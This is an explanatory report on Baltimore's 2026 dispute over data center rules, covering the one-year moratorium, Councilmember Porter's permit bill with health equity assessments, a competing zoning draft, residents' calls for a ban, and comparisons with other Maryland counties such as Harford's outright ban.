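# The 2026 dispute over Baltimore's data center bill

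## How Baltimore came to pause data centers

Council Bill 26-0174 is a proposed zoning law in Baltimore, Maryland, that would require a case-by-case review of every new data center before construction. Councilmember Phylicia Porter, who represents South Baltimore, is its sponsor. A developer would have to apply for a permit and include a health equity assessment of how the project would affect people's health and which groups would bear the effects. The City Council would then vote on the project. Residents packed a hearing on the bill on August 27, 2026, and CBS News' *Baltimore residents push back on proposed data center bill* (2026) covered further opposition at a second hearing on September 24. *Baltimore residents fight City Council over controversial data center bill* (Alvarez, 2026) reported that many opponents allow that the bill may be well intentioned. However, they want the city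 to ban data centers rather than set stricter guidelines for them.

When those hearings took place, the Council had already passed Council Bill 26-0158, a May 2026 moratorium that prohibits new data centers above a certain size for one year while the city studies them. The two sides are therefore arguing mostly about what happens after the moratorium expires.

### What a data center is, and how much power 10 megawatts is

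A data center is a building, or a group of buildings, full of computers that store and process data, usually for people elsewhere. The City of Charlotte's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026), published when the North Carolina city adopted its own moratorium, gives much the same definition. Bank records, hospital files, streamed video and chatbot answers all pass through data centers. The computers run day and night and turn almost all of their electricity into heat, so they need cooling equipment. Most operators also keep diesel generators on site in case the grid fails.

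The data center industry measures a facility's size by the electric power it can draw, in megawatts (MW). A megawatt is a rate, like the speed of a car, so the amount of electricity used depends on how long the facility draws that power. A data center that drew 10 MW for all 8,760 hours of a year would use 87,600 megawatt-hours. The average American household uses a little over 10 megawatt-hours a year, so this would supply just over 8,000 homes. Actual use would usually be lower, since few buildings run at full capacity all the time. Baltimore Fishbowl (2026) and Food & Water Watch's *Baltimore City Council Passes One-Year Data Center Moratorium* (2026) both mistakenly described Baltimore's threshold as 10 megawatts "annually". The moratorium limits capacity and sets no yearly allowance.

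Developers have been proposing larger data centers because of artificial intelligence. Training an AI model means running many specialized chips at once for weeks or months, and more chips are then needed to answer questions from millions of users. The Rockefeller Institute's *Updates on the Cloud* (2026) links the growth in AI demand to more frequent proposals for "hyperscale" data centers, which have at least 5,000 servers. They typically cover more than a million square feet, according to The Banner, a Baltimore news outlet. These buildings have caused most of the worry about electricity, water, noise and air pollution. By June 2026, the Rockefeller Institute had counted 14 states that had considered or were considering a statewide moratorium.

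### How a zoning bill becomes law

Zoning law determines what people may build where. Baltimore's Council has to pass an ordinance to change it, and the steps are the same for a moratorium as for a permit process.

According to a Baltimore City Council guide for residents, a councilmember introduces a bill at a Council meeting, which counts as its first reading. The Council president then assigns it to a committee, and city agencies receive copies and write reports on it. The guide dates from an earlier president's time but agrees in outline with the current rules. For a zoning bill, the Planning Commission, a city body that reviews such bills, also holds a hearing and gives the Council nonbinding advice. WMAR's *Debate over data centers returns to Baltimore City as neighbors oppose legislation* reports that Bill 26-0174 went on to the Council after the commission declined to support it in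 August.

The Land Use and Transportation Committee, which handles zoning bills, then holds its own hearing. Under state law, as reproduced by LegalFix, a Baltimore zoning regulation cannot take effect until after a public hearing, and the city must advertise the time and place in a newspaper at least 15 days ahead. Committee members can amend the bill at this stage. The chair then reports it back to the full Council as favorable, favorable with amendments, unfavorable, or without a recommendation, and that report is the second reading.

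The Council votes on final passage at a bill's third reading. It has 15 members, including its president, and the Baltimore City Department of Legislative Reference's *Rules of the City Council of Baltimore* (2024) puts a majority of all members at eight. The third reading usually takes place at a later meeting than the second. The Council can hold both on the same evening if 12 members agree, according to the March 23 agenda reproduced in tldrgov's *Baltimore City Council* (2026).

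After the Council passes the bill, it goes to the mayor. It becomes law if the mayor signs it or if three regular Council meetings go by without a signature. The mayor can veto it, and the Council can override a veto with the votes of three quarters of its members, which comes to 12.

### From Cohen's proposal to the Council's vote

Council President Zeke Cohen introduced Bill 26-0158 on March 23, 2026, when many residents were angry about their utility bills. The Council had recently held a hearing on charges from Baltimore Gas and Electric (BGE), the company that delivers the city's power and gas. Residents there described bills above $1,000, according to Pryce's *Baltimore considers data center freeze as residents face surging BGE bills* in the Baltimore Sun. BGE spoke to reporters beforehand instead of attending. Cohen presented the moratorium as a way to hold down the cost of living.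 He blamed the higher bills partly on data centers in Northern Virginia, according to CBS News' *Proposed bill in Baltimore would pause data center development in the city*, and did not claim that a data center in Baltimore had raised them.

Besides raising cost, Cohen argued that data centers and the infrastructure that serves them tend to be built in majority-Black neighborhoods, and that in Baltimore those neighborhoods already have worse air, fewer trees and more asthma because of redlining and disinvestment. Councilman Mark Conway objected that one or two people can run thousands of machines, so the buildings bring almost no customers to nearby businesses. Porter spoke about health in South Baltimore, where some councilmembers suspected that a BGE transmission project at the Baltimore Peninsula would serve a data center. BGE replied that it was committed to making large users pay for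 the infrastructure they need.

Maryland's Prince George's County had already adopted a data center moratorium in the fall of 2025, and Baltimore County and Carroll County followed in February 2026. Cohen wanted to use the year-long pause to work out with state lawmakers and advocates what rules would suit the city.

Some of Cohen's allies thought the city did not need to wait a year. The Community Law Center, a nonprofit giving legal help to neighbors worried about a new Johns Hopkins University AI institute, supported the moratorium but wanted permanent zoning rules at the same time. It had been drafting them with Councilwoman Odette Ramos since December. *Trying to get in front of an issue that’s dogged him* (Shen, 2026) describes the draft, which would have confined data centers to industrial and office-industrial zones and required each one to seek approval from the city's zoning board.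 It also set standards for setbacks, noise, vibration, generators and fuel storage. One of the center's lawyers wrote to Ramos that they had already studied the subject, consulted experts and borrowed language from other Maryland jurisdictions. Cohen, when asked about the draft, said he wanted to start with the pause.

The question that divides people over Bill 26-0174, whether to write the rules during the pause or after it, was already open when Cohen announced the moratorium. In March, lawyers working with worried neighbors called for immediate rules. By August, a hall full of worried neighbors opposed a bill to write some. This is less of a reversal than it seems, because the Community Law Center's draft would have explicitly barred data centers from most of the city's zones, while many residents saw the bill they opposed in August as mainly a procedure for approving them.

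In this first round, Porter and Councilman Zac Blanchard sponsored a resolution for an informational hearing, where councilmembers question agencies without voting on a law. Blanchard also had a separate bill to keep data centers out of tax increment financing districts, where the city uses future property tax revenue to pay for development. The Public Health and Environment Committee held the hearing on May 6. The agenda in tldrgov's *Public Health & Environment Committee* (2026) lists the city's planning, law, finance, health and public works departments as required to appear. It lists two state bodies as invited, the Public Service Commission, which regulates utilities, and the Office of People's Counsel, which represents residential customers.

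Testimony was divided. According to Govly's *City Council Hearing* (2026), a summary of the session, some speakers cited jobs, tax revenue and data center projects in Frederick County, Maryland, that they considered successful. Others raised water and energy use, noise, diesel generator exhaust and the burden on already vulnerable neighborhoods. Councilmembers left with plans for more hearings and for the moratorium.

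The Land Use and Transportation Committee heard Cohen's bill the next morning, May 7. Particle News' *Baltimore Council Panel Advances One-Year Moratorium on Large Data Centers* reports about two hours of testimony, much of it from environmental and faith groups. Raychel Gadson, a resident, told the committee that the technology was outpacing the power grid and the government's ability to regulate it, and that a building for computers that employs almost nobody is not an investment in a city. Brittany Baker of the Chesapeake Climate Action Network argued that developers whose projects were allowed to proceed during the pause would gain political influence over the rules the city was about to write.

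The committee amended the bill before approving it. According to Govly's *City Council Hearing* (2026), the amendments clarified the definition of a data center, excluded certain facilities such as hospitals and research institutions, and required a study with community engagement. They also ended the moratorium automatically after one year and delayed its start by 30 days so that agencies could plan enforcement. The title of Cohen's bill in March had already provided for some of its provisions to terminate. CBS News' *Baltimore moves closer to pausing data center construction in the city* quoted Cohen as saying that the study requirement put in writing a commitment to examine the impacts and "develop standards during that one year". Baker's organization endorsed the amended version.

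The full Council passed the bill on Monday, May 11. Only a weekend separated that meeting from the committee's vote, so the second and third readings must have taken place on the same evening. The Council's rules require 12 votes for this, which suggests that at least four fifths of the members were willing to hurry the bill through. Govly's summary of a May meeting mentions the moratorium and says that several bills had both readings on the same day.

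Supporters had different views of what the study was for. Cohen saw it as a step toward standards and "thoughtful guardrails", which assumes the city may one day host data centers under good rules. Jomar Lloyd of Food & Water Watch, an environmental group that campaigns for moratoriums, welcomed the vote as a chance to find out "if — not how" data centers could coexist with the needs of Baltimoreans. The law was compatible with both views for a year, but Porter's bill was not, because it set out a procedure for approving data centers. When the bill came up for a hearing that summer, people who had been on the same side in May disagreed about it.

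### What the moratorium covers

The moratorium uses the zoning code to prohibit data centers everywhere in the city. CBS News noted at the time of the committee vote that Baltimore had no existing ban on them.

The bill as Cohen introduced it, which Shen quoted, defines a data center as "a facility or a portion of a facility" that people use for "remote" storage, processing and distribution of data, and that is "capable of" drawing at least 10 MW. Because a portion of a facility can qualify, a developer could not avoid the ban by putting the computers in one wing of a warehouse. "Remote" seems to refer to computing done for users elsewhere, which would exclude a factory whose computers run its own machines. "Capable of" means that the building's capacity counts, so one fitted out for 12 MW falls under the ban even if its owner plans to draw only 6.

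The law's definition of a data center excludes facilities below 10 MW, which may matter as much as what it includes. The Baltimore Sun noted this exclusion in a story that the Miami Herald ran as *Johns Hopkins advances $192M data center as Baltimore debates moratorium*. A developer could still propose a 9 MW building, subject to the rest of the zoning code, and it could use up to 78,840 megawatt-hours a year. The Community Law Center's draft had no such minimum. It covered any building that houses computers to process "large amounts of data". A separate, stricter rule would have allowed data centers of up to 1 MW that belong to some other use only in one type of educational zone.

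At the May 7 hearing, the Baltimore Development Corporation, the city's development agency, worried that the law might catch large users of electricity that are not data centers, and asked for a threshold of 25 MW. The committee kept it at 10 MW. Cohen answered that an amendment had already dealt with the problem. WCBM's *Baltimore City Council considers data center moratorium* quoted him as saying that a building that isn't a data center isn't prohibited. That looks right from the text. A steel mill that draws 30 MW does not store or distribute data, so the first half of the definition already excludes it, and raising the threshold would make no difference.

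The exclusion for research institutions could apply to a project at Johns Hopkins University. In the same week as the committee hearing, a state board approved $9.04 million toward a new data center at the university's Bayview campus, part of a $192 million expansion of its research computing. The 25,000-square-foot building will be a small fraction of the size of a hyperscale data center, and the university says it will serve fields such as public health, engineering and astronomy. The Sun's story gives no figure for its power. If it stays under 10 MW, the moratorium does not apply, and if it goes over, the exclusion would probably protect it. The moratorium falls well short of stopping every data center in Baltimore, though headlines about a one-year ban can suggest otherwise.

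### When the pause began and when it ends

Accounts differ on when the bill became law. In a May 13 statement, the NAACP (2026) said Mayor Brandon Scott had drawn on its research to "sign off" on the moratorium, which would date the law to May. But the same statement dates the Council's vote to May 13, two days after it took place. Groups that followed the bill more closely described it as unsigned that week. CCAN Action Fund's *Data Center Moratorium Bill Passes Baltimore City Council*, written the day after the vote, described what the bill would do "if signed", and both Baltimore Fishbowl and Food & Water Watch reported that it was on its way to the mayor.

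June is the better-supported date for the mayor's signature. WCBM's *Mayor Scott signed 29 bills this week* (2026), published June 24 with a link to a Baltimore Sun story of June 23, lists the one-year moratorium among the bills and says the signing made them official. Scott therefore signed it on about June 22 or 23, six weeks after the Council's vote. The NAACP most likely mistook his support for the bill for his signature.

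The deadline of the city's study fits both versions, so it can't settle which is correct. The study is to take nine months and is due by March 2027. A law signed on May 13 would have taken effect in mid-June, after its 30-day delay, and nine months from either then or a signature in late June ends in March.

If the 30 days run from a signature in late June, the moratorium took effect around July 22, 2026. WCBM's *Baltimore City Council introduces one-year moratorium on data centers* described the original proposal as lasting one year from enactment, which would end the pause in late June 2027. If the committee's amendments instead count the year from the day the law took effect, the pause would end in late July 2027. These dates are estimates from news reports, and the signed ordinance would give the exact ones.

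The one-month difference matters because a study that arrives at the end of March 2027 would leave the Council three to four months to turn its findings into law before the prohibition lapses. Bill 26-0158 took seven weeks to pass after it was introduced and six more to get the mayor's signature, even though it was short and had the Council president's support. A zoning law with detailed standards for noise, generators and siting would have to move about as fast, even if it were introduced the day the study came out.

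## The case for writing rules now

Councilmember Porter wants the City Council to pass permanent rules before the moratorium runs out. If the Council passes nothing else by mid-2027, a developer could again propose a data center of any size under the ordinary zoning code. At the Planning Commission's hearing on August 27, Porter called the moratorium "not public policy" and the city "fully unprotected at this point", according to WMAR. She probably meant that the moratorium, though a law, postpones the decision about what Baltimore will allow in the long run.

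"Fully unprotected" is too strong for the largest projects, which the moratorium prohibits, but more accurate for those under its 10 MW threshold. If Porter's bill covers these smaller projects, it would add a restriction as soon as it took effect, which would be a good reason to pass it before the moratorium ends. If the bill covers only projects of 10 MW or more, it would do little until the moratorium ends.

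Porter also worries that the federal government could challenge the moratorium, which might leave Baltimore without any restriction before the year is up. The commissioners did not share this concern. Her argument supports her bill only if a permit process would be easier to defend than a temporary ban.

Porter also assumes that developers will keep coming. She told the commission that the industry and the growth of AI are "not going to stop". Alvarez reported that some residents worry the Council regards data centers as "inevitable". Porter, however, sees the industry's growth as a reason to have a way to refuse projects. She said her bill "does not greenlight data centers" and "strategically and administratively blocks development at every step" when a project does not suit the community.

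Porter's own district included a possible data center site, at the Baltimore Peninsula. CBS News reported that by March, the Office of People's Counsel had called for an investigation into BGE's transmission project there. Porter said then that she wanted the city to consider residents' future health as well as their present health. Her bill's health equity assessment would make developers address the same concern.

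### What Bill 26-0174 would require

Porter summarized the bill for the commission as "conditional use by ordinance, health equity review, public participation, and accountable decision-making". "Conditional use by ordinance" means the Council would have to pass a law for each site. The reports by WMAR and CBS News agree with Porter's outline, but many details that would determine how strict the bill is remain unclear.

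One of these is the definition of a data center, including whether there is a minimum size. If the bill uses the moratorium's 10 MW threshold, developers could avoid the review by building just below it. With no threshold, a company might need an ordinance from the Council to put a server room in its own office.

It is also unclear in which zoning districts a developer could apply. Zoning codes usually make a use conditional in some districts and prohibit it in others, so the list of districts can matter as much as the review. A bill that allowed applications only in heavy industrial zones would rule out most of the city. If it allowed them everywhere, the Council would have to consider each site individually.

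The Council's part is easier to describe, because Baltimore already approves other land uses by ordinance. The agenda for March 23, 2026, which tldrgov reproduced, has several examples. One bill would let the owner of 6901 Reisterstown Road convert a single-family house into three homes, and another would allow live entertainment at 1421 Ridgely Street. Each concerns a single address and would permit the new use "subject to certain conditions". A third bill, which the mayor had signed five days earlier, rezoned 6101 Bowleys Lane and permitted a commercial composting facility there.

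A data center would presumably follow the same route, with its own bill, hearings and a vote of the full Council. Councilmembers introduced the three bills on the March agenda in 2025, as the bill numbers show, so even converting one house took at least eleven weeks. A data center would probably take longer, given how many people came to oppose a bill that did not propose any particular building.

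This procedure already gives residents several chances to speak, so it isn't clear what Porter's bill would add to public participation. It might require meetings in the affected neighborhood or give residents time to respond to the developer's assessment, but WMAR's report mentions only "public input".

The health equity assessment is the bill's main addition to the ordinary process, and it is unclear who would prepare it. A consultant hired by the developer would be working for a client with an interest in the result. The city's Health Department would be more independent but would need staff and money for the work. It is also unclear who would judge whether an assessment was adequate, and whether a finding of serious harm would stop a project or only be something for councilmembers to consider.

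For comparison, the council of Montgomery County, a Maryland suburb of Washington, introduced a zoning amendment on January 20, 2026, that would allow new data centers only in industrial zones and only as a conditional use. A week later, the council's Office of Legislative Oversight published its *RESJ Impact Statement* (2026), a review of how the amendment would affect racial equity and social justice. The statement sets out the standards an applicant would have to meet and maps where data centers could go.

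The Montgomery County review assesses the zoning amendment as a whole. Porter's bill would require an assessment of each project, which could account for the generators a developer planned to install and the health of the people living beside them. These assessments would be more specific, but the city would have to pay for or check a new one for every application.

Porter's choice of a conditional use has some outside support. The AI Now Institute's *Local Interventions*, a guide for local governments from a research group critical of large technology companies, recommends conditional use permits for data centers. It also recommends that cities keep enforcing the terms of approval after a building opens, with the power to revoke its permit or certificate of occupancy. It cites Benton County, Arkansas, as a weak example, where the penalty for violating the data center ordinance is $1,000,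 an amount a company worth billions could pay indefinitely. Porter's bill may contain stronger penalties, but the news reports don't describe any.

The bill's effective date could matter just as much. Porter presents the permit process as "what should come next" after the moratorium. The final text would have to make that order clear, because the moratorium lists data centers as a prohibited use and her bill would list them as a conditional one. If the bill took effect during the moratorium without preserving the prohibition, a developer could argue that the newer law had replaced the prohibition.

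### From introduction to the September hearing

Porter probably introduced the bill in April 2026. The last new bill on the Council's March 23 agenda was number 26-0162, so Porter's bill, 26-0174, came later. Govly's summary, *City Council Meeting; April 27, 2026* (2026), lists health equity assessments for data centers among the subjects of bills the Council advanced. It gives no bill number, but the description fits Porter's bill. "Advanced" most likely means the Council sent the bill to committee, since the Planning Commission did not consider it until August.

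If that is right, the Council had the bill two weeks before the moratorium passed on May 11. That makes it less likely that Porter wrote the bill to cut the moratorium or its study short. She and the Council president were each working on a response to data centers at the same time, and his passed first.

The bill also preceded the informational hearing that Porter and Councilman Blanchard had requested to examine the benefits and risks of data centers, according to a Baltimore Sun story on ArcaMax. Their resolution, on the March 23 agenda, asked city agencies about "best practices for data center zoning, use standards, and other development standards" and about technology that could limit the effects on health and the environment. These questions suggest that the two expected to write rules. But the hearing took place on May 6, so the bill could not reflect the agencies' answers unless Porter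 amended it afterward.

On August 27 the Planning Commission declined to support the bill, but the commissioners agreed with Porter that the current city study should include a health equity assessment. The moratorium law already requires the study to cover environmental and public health, energy infrastructure, utility customers and the economy, according to Baltimore Fishbowl. An equity assessment would also examine which residents bear the effects.

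Including the assessment in the study would meet only part of Porter's aim. The study could identify neighborhoods where people already have high rates of asthma or live close to heavy industry, but it could provide little information about a particular building that nobody has proposed yet. Her bill would provide for assessments of particular buildings, and the Council could use the study's findings as a starting point for them.

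The bill then went to the Land Use and Transportation Committee, which scheduled a hearing for the morning of September 24. The next day, *What we learned this week about Baltimore’s plans for data centers* (Opilo, 2026) described the Council as still considering new regulations. The bill's status after September 25, 2026, is unknown, and there is no report of a vote by the committee or the full Council.

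The bill's slow progress somewhat supports Porter's argument for starting early. If she introduced it on April 27, it took 150 days to reach its committee hearing. The city study is due at the end of March 2027. A bill introduced then and moving at the same speed would get its hearing in late August, about a month after the later of the moratorium's two likely end dates.

The Council could move faster if it had to, as it did with the moratorium, and it had little reason to hurry on Porter's bill while the largest projects were already on hold. It could also briefly extend the moratorium. Porter's timing argument is therefore strongest for someone who doubts that the Council would do either. A defender of her bill could add that if the Council passed rules now, it could still amend them once the study is finished.

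### The Community Law Center's draft

Before Porter proposed permanent rules, the Community Law Center had already been drafting some with Councilwoman Odette Ramos. Their zoning draft differs from both the moratorium and Porter's bill.

| | Moratorium | Porter's bill | Community Law Center draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size | 10 MW or more | Unclear | No general minimum; separate rule for accessory data centers up to 1 MW |
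| Location | Prohibited citywide | Unclear | Industrial and office-industrial zones; accessory data centers in one type of educational zone |
| Who can approve a project | No one during the pause | City Council | Zoning board |
| Health equity assessment | Not for each project | With each application | None reported |
| Building and operating standards | None | Unclear | Includes noise, setbacks and generators |
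| Duration | One year | Permanent | Permanent |

The center's urgency comes partly from its work for neighbors of the Johns Hopkins AI institute. The university was planning two four-story buildings with 500,000 square feet of offices, laboratories and classrooms on nearly 10 acres. Neighbors feared the university would one day use the buildings as a data center, which it repeatedly denied. At a city hearing in December, Council President Cohen asked Hopkins representatives to repeat their promise, and they did so aloud. By March, neighbors were still waiting for the promise in writing, according to Shen.

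A zoning rule would have made the promise less important, because the neighbors would no longer have had to rely on the university's intentions. The moratorium may not have helped them much, since it excluded research institutions.

The draft deals with this situation much more directly, through its rule for accessory data centers, which belong to another use of the property, such as a university's computers on its own campus. Even these would need the zoning board's approval. A 1 MW facility running at full power all year would use about as much electricity as 800 homes. A facility larger than 1 MW would presumably count as an ordinary data center and have to go in an industrial or office-industrial zone, so a university could not convert a campus building into a large data center without a change in the law.

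The draft's main definition would also be harder to avoid than the moratorium's. The word "remote" in Cohen's original bill leaves some doubt about whether it covers a company that runs a data center for its own use. The draft explicitly covers both buildings where many customers rent space for their computers and buildings that serve only their owner.

The bill's definition of a data center also includes anything that meets the definition in Section 11-239 of Maryland's tax law, which concerns a sales tax exemption for data centers. A company would therefore have trouble calling its building a data center to get the tax exemption and something else to get a zoning permit.

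The center's lawyers had several reasons for not wanting another year of study. In the email to Ramos, Christina Schoppert Devereux wrote that they had followed published guidelines from the Southern Environmental Law Center. They wanted Ramos to introduce the draft as soon as possible so that councilmembers could see the wording and discuss it at public hearings. Devereux also feared that companies would take advantage of communities while the city waited.

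This argument is more convincing for zoning than for electricity. Noise limits, setbacks and fuel storage are familiar zoning subjects, and Baltimore could reasonably adapt rules that another county had already tested. The draft's standards for lighting, landscaping and notice to neighbors hardly need a nine-month study. The center's lawyers said they had studied data center zoning, and their case against more study is strongest on that subject. But a large data center's effect on Baltimore's power lines and electric bills depends on BGE's local network, and the city has less outside experience to draw on.

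Writing rules and studying the subject may also be more compatible than either side suggested. Montgomery County's council asked its analysts for a broader report on data centers while it was considering its zoning amendment. Baltimore could have introduced the center's draft in March, held hearings on it during the moratorium and revised it when the study arrived.

The center and Porter agree that Baltimore should write permanent rules soon, but they differ on who should apply them. Under the center's draft, the Board of Municipal and Zoning Appeals, whose members are appointed, would check each application against standards written in advance, so developers and neighbors would know much of what to expect. Porter would have elected councilmembers decide. Residents could vote them out for approving an unpopular project, which is presumably what she means by "accountable decision-making",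 but developers could also lobby the fifteen members.

Limiting data centers to industrial zones would direct them toward South Baltimore neighborhoods such as Curtis Bay, where some of the people Porter represents live close to heavy industry and already face more pollution. The draft's noise and generator standards would help, but a health equity assessment could also consider pollution from other nearby sources. The two proposals could be combined, with the center's zones and standards setting a minimum and Porter's assessment applying to any project that met them.

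There is no sign that anyone has tried this. Ramos had not introduced the center's draft by March 24, and she did not respond to Shen's request for comment. It is unclear whether she introduced it later or whether any of its standards ended up in Porter's bill.

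## The case for a permanent ban

Many residents who opposed Porter's bill objected to the city having any procedure for approving data centers. A law that lists conditions for a building implies that a building meeting them should go ahead, so in their view the bill would commit Baltimore to accepting data centers and leave only the details open. They argue that if the city does not want data centers, it should ban them outright.

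One opponent in Alvarez's report compared developers to vampires who want to come to Baltimore. The opponent said the bill laid the groundwork for admitting only "the right vampires" and suggested "No vampires" instead.

A ban would also make it easier for residents to oppose data centers. Under a permit process, developers could apply at one address after another, and the neighbors of each site would have to organize, read a technical assessment and testify. With a ban in force, a developer would have to persuade the Council to change a citywide policy, and people from every neighborhood would have a reason to turn up. A ban would probably help most in places where few residents can spend a weekday morning at City Hall. But the city would also turn away a project whose neighbors wanted it.

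### What residents asked for

Residents were publicly calling for a ban well before the August hearing. On June 29 they rallied in front of City Hall, where Alvarez photographed them with signs reading "No Data Centers" and "Ban Data Centers Now!" It is unclear who organized the rally or how many people came. Mayor Scott had signed the moratorium about a week earlier, so the demonstrators were asking for more than the pause they already had.

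An earlier rally at City Hall, on May 7, had the more modest aim of urging the Council to pass the moratorium. CCAN Action Fund, the political arm of the Chesapeake Climate Action Network, rallied with Interfaith Power and Light and the local group Sacred Parks and Waterways. Brittany Baker, CCAN Action Fund's Maryland director, said the pause would give "state and local regulations time to catch up". That is an argument for writing good rules, and someone who accepts it could end up supporting a permit process.

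The Planning Commission's August 27 hearing drew a packed crowd, including dozens of residents, after the bill attracted attention on social media. WMAR reported that many speakers wanted to limit or prevent data centers in Baltimore, which are two different positions. The one resident it quoted, Hillary Gonzalez, asked the commission to allow time for the city study. She also said people were upset at "even the mere thought of a data center coming to Baltimore".

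At the Land Use and Transportation Committee's hearing on September 24, opponents again called for a ban. CBS News titled its video "Some Baltimore residents push for data center ban", and "some" is probably accurate, though the witnesses' names and the turnout are unclear. The committee met in the morning, when many people with daytime jobs could not have come.

Residents who want a ban and residents who want the study finished first could both oppose Porter's bill, and many people may hold both views. Gonzalez's request would delay the bill whatever she hopes the study will find. If the study concluded that Baltimore could host data centers safely under strict rules, residents who had only wanted the study would have little reason to keep objecting, but firm supporters of a ban would still object.

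Angie McCarthy, who chairs a coalition of 62 Maryland environmental and community organizations, sees a permanent ban as a last resort. She told Nachman (2026), in *Counties scramble to respond to data centers, setting moratoriums, a ban*, that a permanent ban may be the answer where a county and its residents cannot agree on regulations.

Some elected officials also want stricter laws than the ones they have voted for. Krystal Oriadha, who chairs the Prince George's County Council, sponsored a two-year pause but told Spotlight PA (2026) that she has always supported a full ban and that her colleagues would accept only two years. She said a plan to turn the Landover Mall into a data center campus had "awakened everyone". Counting only the bans that have passed may therefore understate support for them in Maryland.

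Councils have mostly chosen temporary pauses over permanent bans. On September 21, three days before the hearing in Baltimore, Anne Arundel County's council voted unanimously for a 15-month moratorium. Gellman (2026) reported in *Anne Arundel County opts for 15-month data center moratorium over outright ban* that the moratorium exempts the expansion of existing facilities, such as a 109,455-square-foot data center in Severn.

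### The dispute over the Johns Hopkins institute

Part of the distrust in Baltimore comes from the Data Science and AI Institute that Johns Hopkins University is building at Remington Avenue and Wyman Park Drive, on the southwest side of its main campus. Shen reported that many people who live nearby fear it will one day become a data center, despite the university's denials.

The dispute began as much over trees as over computers. The university's project involved removing city-owned street trees. Residents held "save-the-trees" protests for months, and about 1,800 people signed a petition against it. In December 2025 the project came before the Board of Estimates, which approves city contracts and was chaired that day by Council President Cohen. The university needed the board's permission to cut down the trees, close Wyman Park Drive and make stormwater improvements.

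The board approved the request once the university's representatives had repeated aloud their promise that there would be no data center. Gonzalez, a member of Sacred Parks and Waterways, blamed Cohen for the lack of a written promise. "Strange how they're dragging their feet," she told Shen in March.

The board had the most leverage before it voted, when the university still needed the city's permission, and it could probably have asked for a signed commitment then. Once it had granted permission, neighbors had to rely on the university's goodwill and on Cohen's willingness to press for a written commitment. There is no sign that Hopkins intends to break its word, and the separate data center it plans at its Bayview campus gives it another place to put research computers. But the institute's buildings could stand for decades, and a future university president might not feel bound by what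 a representative said at a hearing in 2025.

Cohen's statements added to the suspicion. In December he was enthusiastic about the institute and said AI would "play a major role in the future" of the city and the world. In March, announcing the moratorium, he warned that the buildings needed for AI could raise electric rates and harm neighborhoods that had already suffered from disinvestment. A person can welcome AI research and still object to a hyperscale data center, but Gonzalez was unconvinced and accused him of protecting residents from data centers only "as long as they're not in his neighborhood".

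This history helps explain why a permit process did not reassure people. Porter's bill would rely on councilmembers to attach conditions to each project, put them in writing and see that the city enforced them. Residents near the institute had just watched a city board accept a spoken promise and approve a project they opposed.

If the Council only removed the moratorium's end date, however, the resulting ban would still exempt research institutions and any facility below 10 MW, so Hopkins might be free to convert part of the institute. To prevent that, neighbors would need a ban with a broader definition or a separate written agreement with Hopkins.

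### Secrecy and lost votes elsewhere in Maryland

Events in other counties have given Baltimore residents more reason to be suspicious. Melissa Emmal of Calvert County, in southern Maryland, learned that a data center might be coming from Amazon Web Services job listings for her area. According to Hines-Acosta (2026), emails show that county staff had been talking to developers for years before any of them applied. Baker blamed public distrust partly on private deals and nondisclosure agreements between companies and local leaders, which leave residents with a "vacuum of information".

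No comparable emails have come to light in Baltimore. The closest parallel is the suspicion about BGE's transmission project at the Baltimore Peninsula. A public permit process could reduce this kind of secrecy because a developer would have to apply openly before building, but it would do less about conversations before the application.

Frederick County shows how residents can lose even when a county follows a public process. A work group there spent time on recommendations for data center rules, and in December the county council enlarged the data center zone around the Quantum Frederick project to about 2,600 acres, 1,000 more than the planning commission had recommended. Organizers collected more than 20,000 signatures to put the decision to a referendum, but data center companies challenged the petition, and on June 30 the Maryland Supreme Court kept the referendum off the ballot. Nachman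 also quoted County Executive Jessica Fitzwater as saying that the county has no mechanism to take back approvals it has already given.

Supporters of the Frederick rules point out that before the vote, developers could use 5,000 acres of industrial land across the county, and the new zone confined them to about half that area. Councilmember Brad Young said he had wanted to limit data centers to one area, regulate them strictly and tax them heavily. Someone in Baltimore who would accept a few well-regulated data centers might consider that a good result, but someone who wants none would object that Frederick began by writing guidelines and now has a hyperscale campus under construction.

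The Frederick council also departed from its planning commission's advice. Baltimore's council could do the same by passing Porter's bill, which the city's Planning Commission declined to support.

### How Harford County banned data centers

Supporters of a ban have a recent example in Harford County, northeast of Baltimore, which in June 2026 became the first county in Maryland to prohibit data centers outright. Bansil (2026) reported in *How 2 political outsiders led the push* that it was still the only one in mid-September. The town of Warrenton, Virginia, has the only other outright ban in the Chesapeake Bay region, according to Hines-Acosta.

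The campaign started after Bryan Cornell heard a rumor in April that the Mountain Branch Golf Course, behind the house he had built on his grandparents' farm, might become a data center campus. He told Nachman that he panicked and thought about selling. Instead, he and Krissy Flatau, who lives across the street from the course, founded Our Land, Our Home, Our Harford. Residents then pressed their case at more than 10 consecutive council meetings, by Hines-Acosta's count.

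The county council's first response was a temporary pause. Councilman Jacob Bennett introduced a 90-day moratorium bill on April 21, according to a WMAR-2 News timeline, though Baltimore Fishbowl (2026) reports the length as 180 days. Bennett said the pause would give officials time to study data centers and draft rules for them, which is close to the reason Cohen gave for Baltimore's moratorium.

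That explanation alarmed County Executive Bob Cassilly. He said the discussion had opened what many residents saw as "Pandora's Box", and on May 6 he proposed a permanent ban "rather than creating a legislative pathway for these projects", Baltimore Fishbowl reported. Cornell and Flatau also believed that a moratorium would lead to more data centers. Baltimore residents have made the same argument against Porter's bill. Their argument is somewhat stronger because her bill contains an approval process, while Bennett's would only have allowed time to write one.

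Cassilly had earlier sounded more open to study. In a reply on the petition page *Stop Data Centers in Harford County, MD*, apparently written before he proposed the ban, he opposed bringing data centers there but said the county needed "a far better understanding" of possible safeguards before considering any legislation. By June he argued that a moratorium would serve no purpose because the county had done its research and found that it lacked the electricity for hyperscale data centers.

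On May 19, the council withdrew the moratorium and amended Cassilly's bill to make it emergency legislation, which takes effect as soon as the county executive signs it. Every seat at the hearing in Bel Air was full and people waited in the lobby, according to WMAR-2 News' *Harford County Council moves forward with emergency legislation to ban data centers*. Residents had asked for emergency legislation the week before, and Bennett told the meeting that an emergency ban would make his own bill unnecessary.

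The owner of the golf course, Bill Vasilakopoulos, asked for strict standards on power, water and noise instead of a pause or a ban. His general manager offered a community benefits agreement with commitments on land preservation and local jobs, and labor union leaders also supported the project. WCBM's *Harford County becomes first Maryland county to ban data centers* (2026) quotes a later letter in which Vasilakopoulos complained that the county had not put its supporting studies in the public record. His objection is fair, because the county based a permanent law on its own research.

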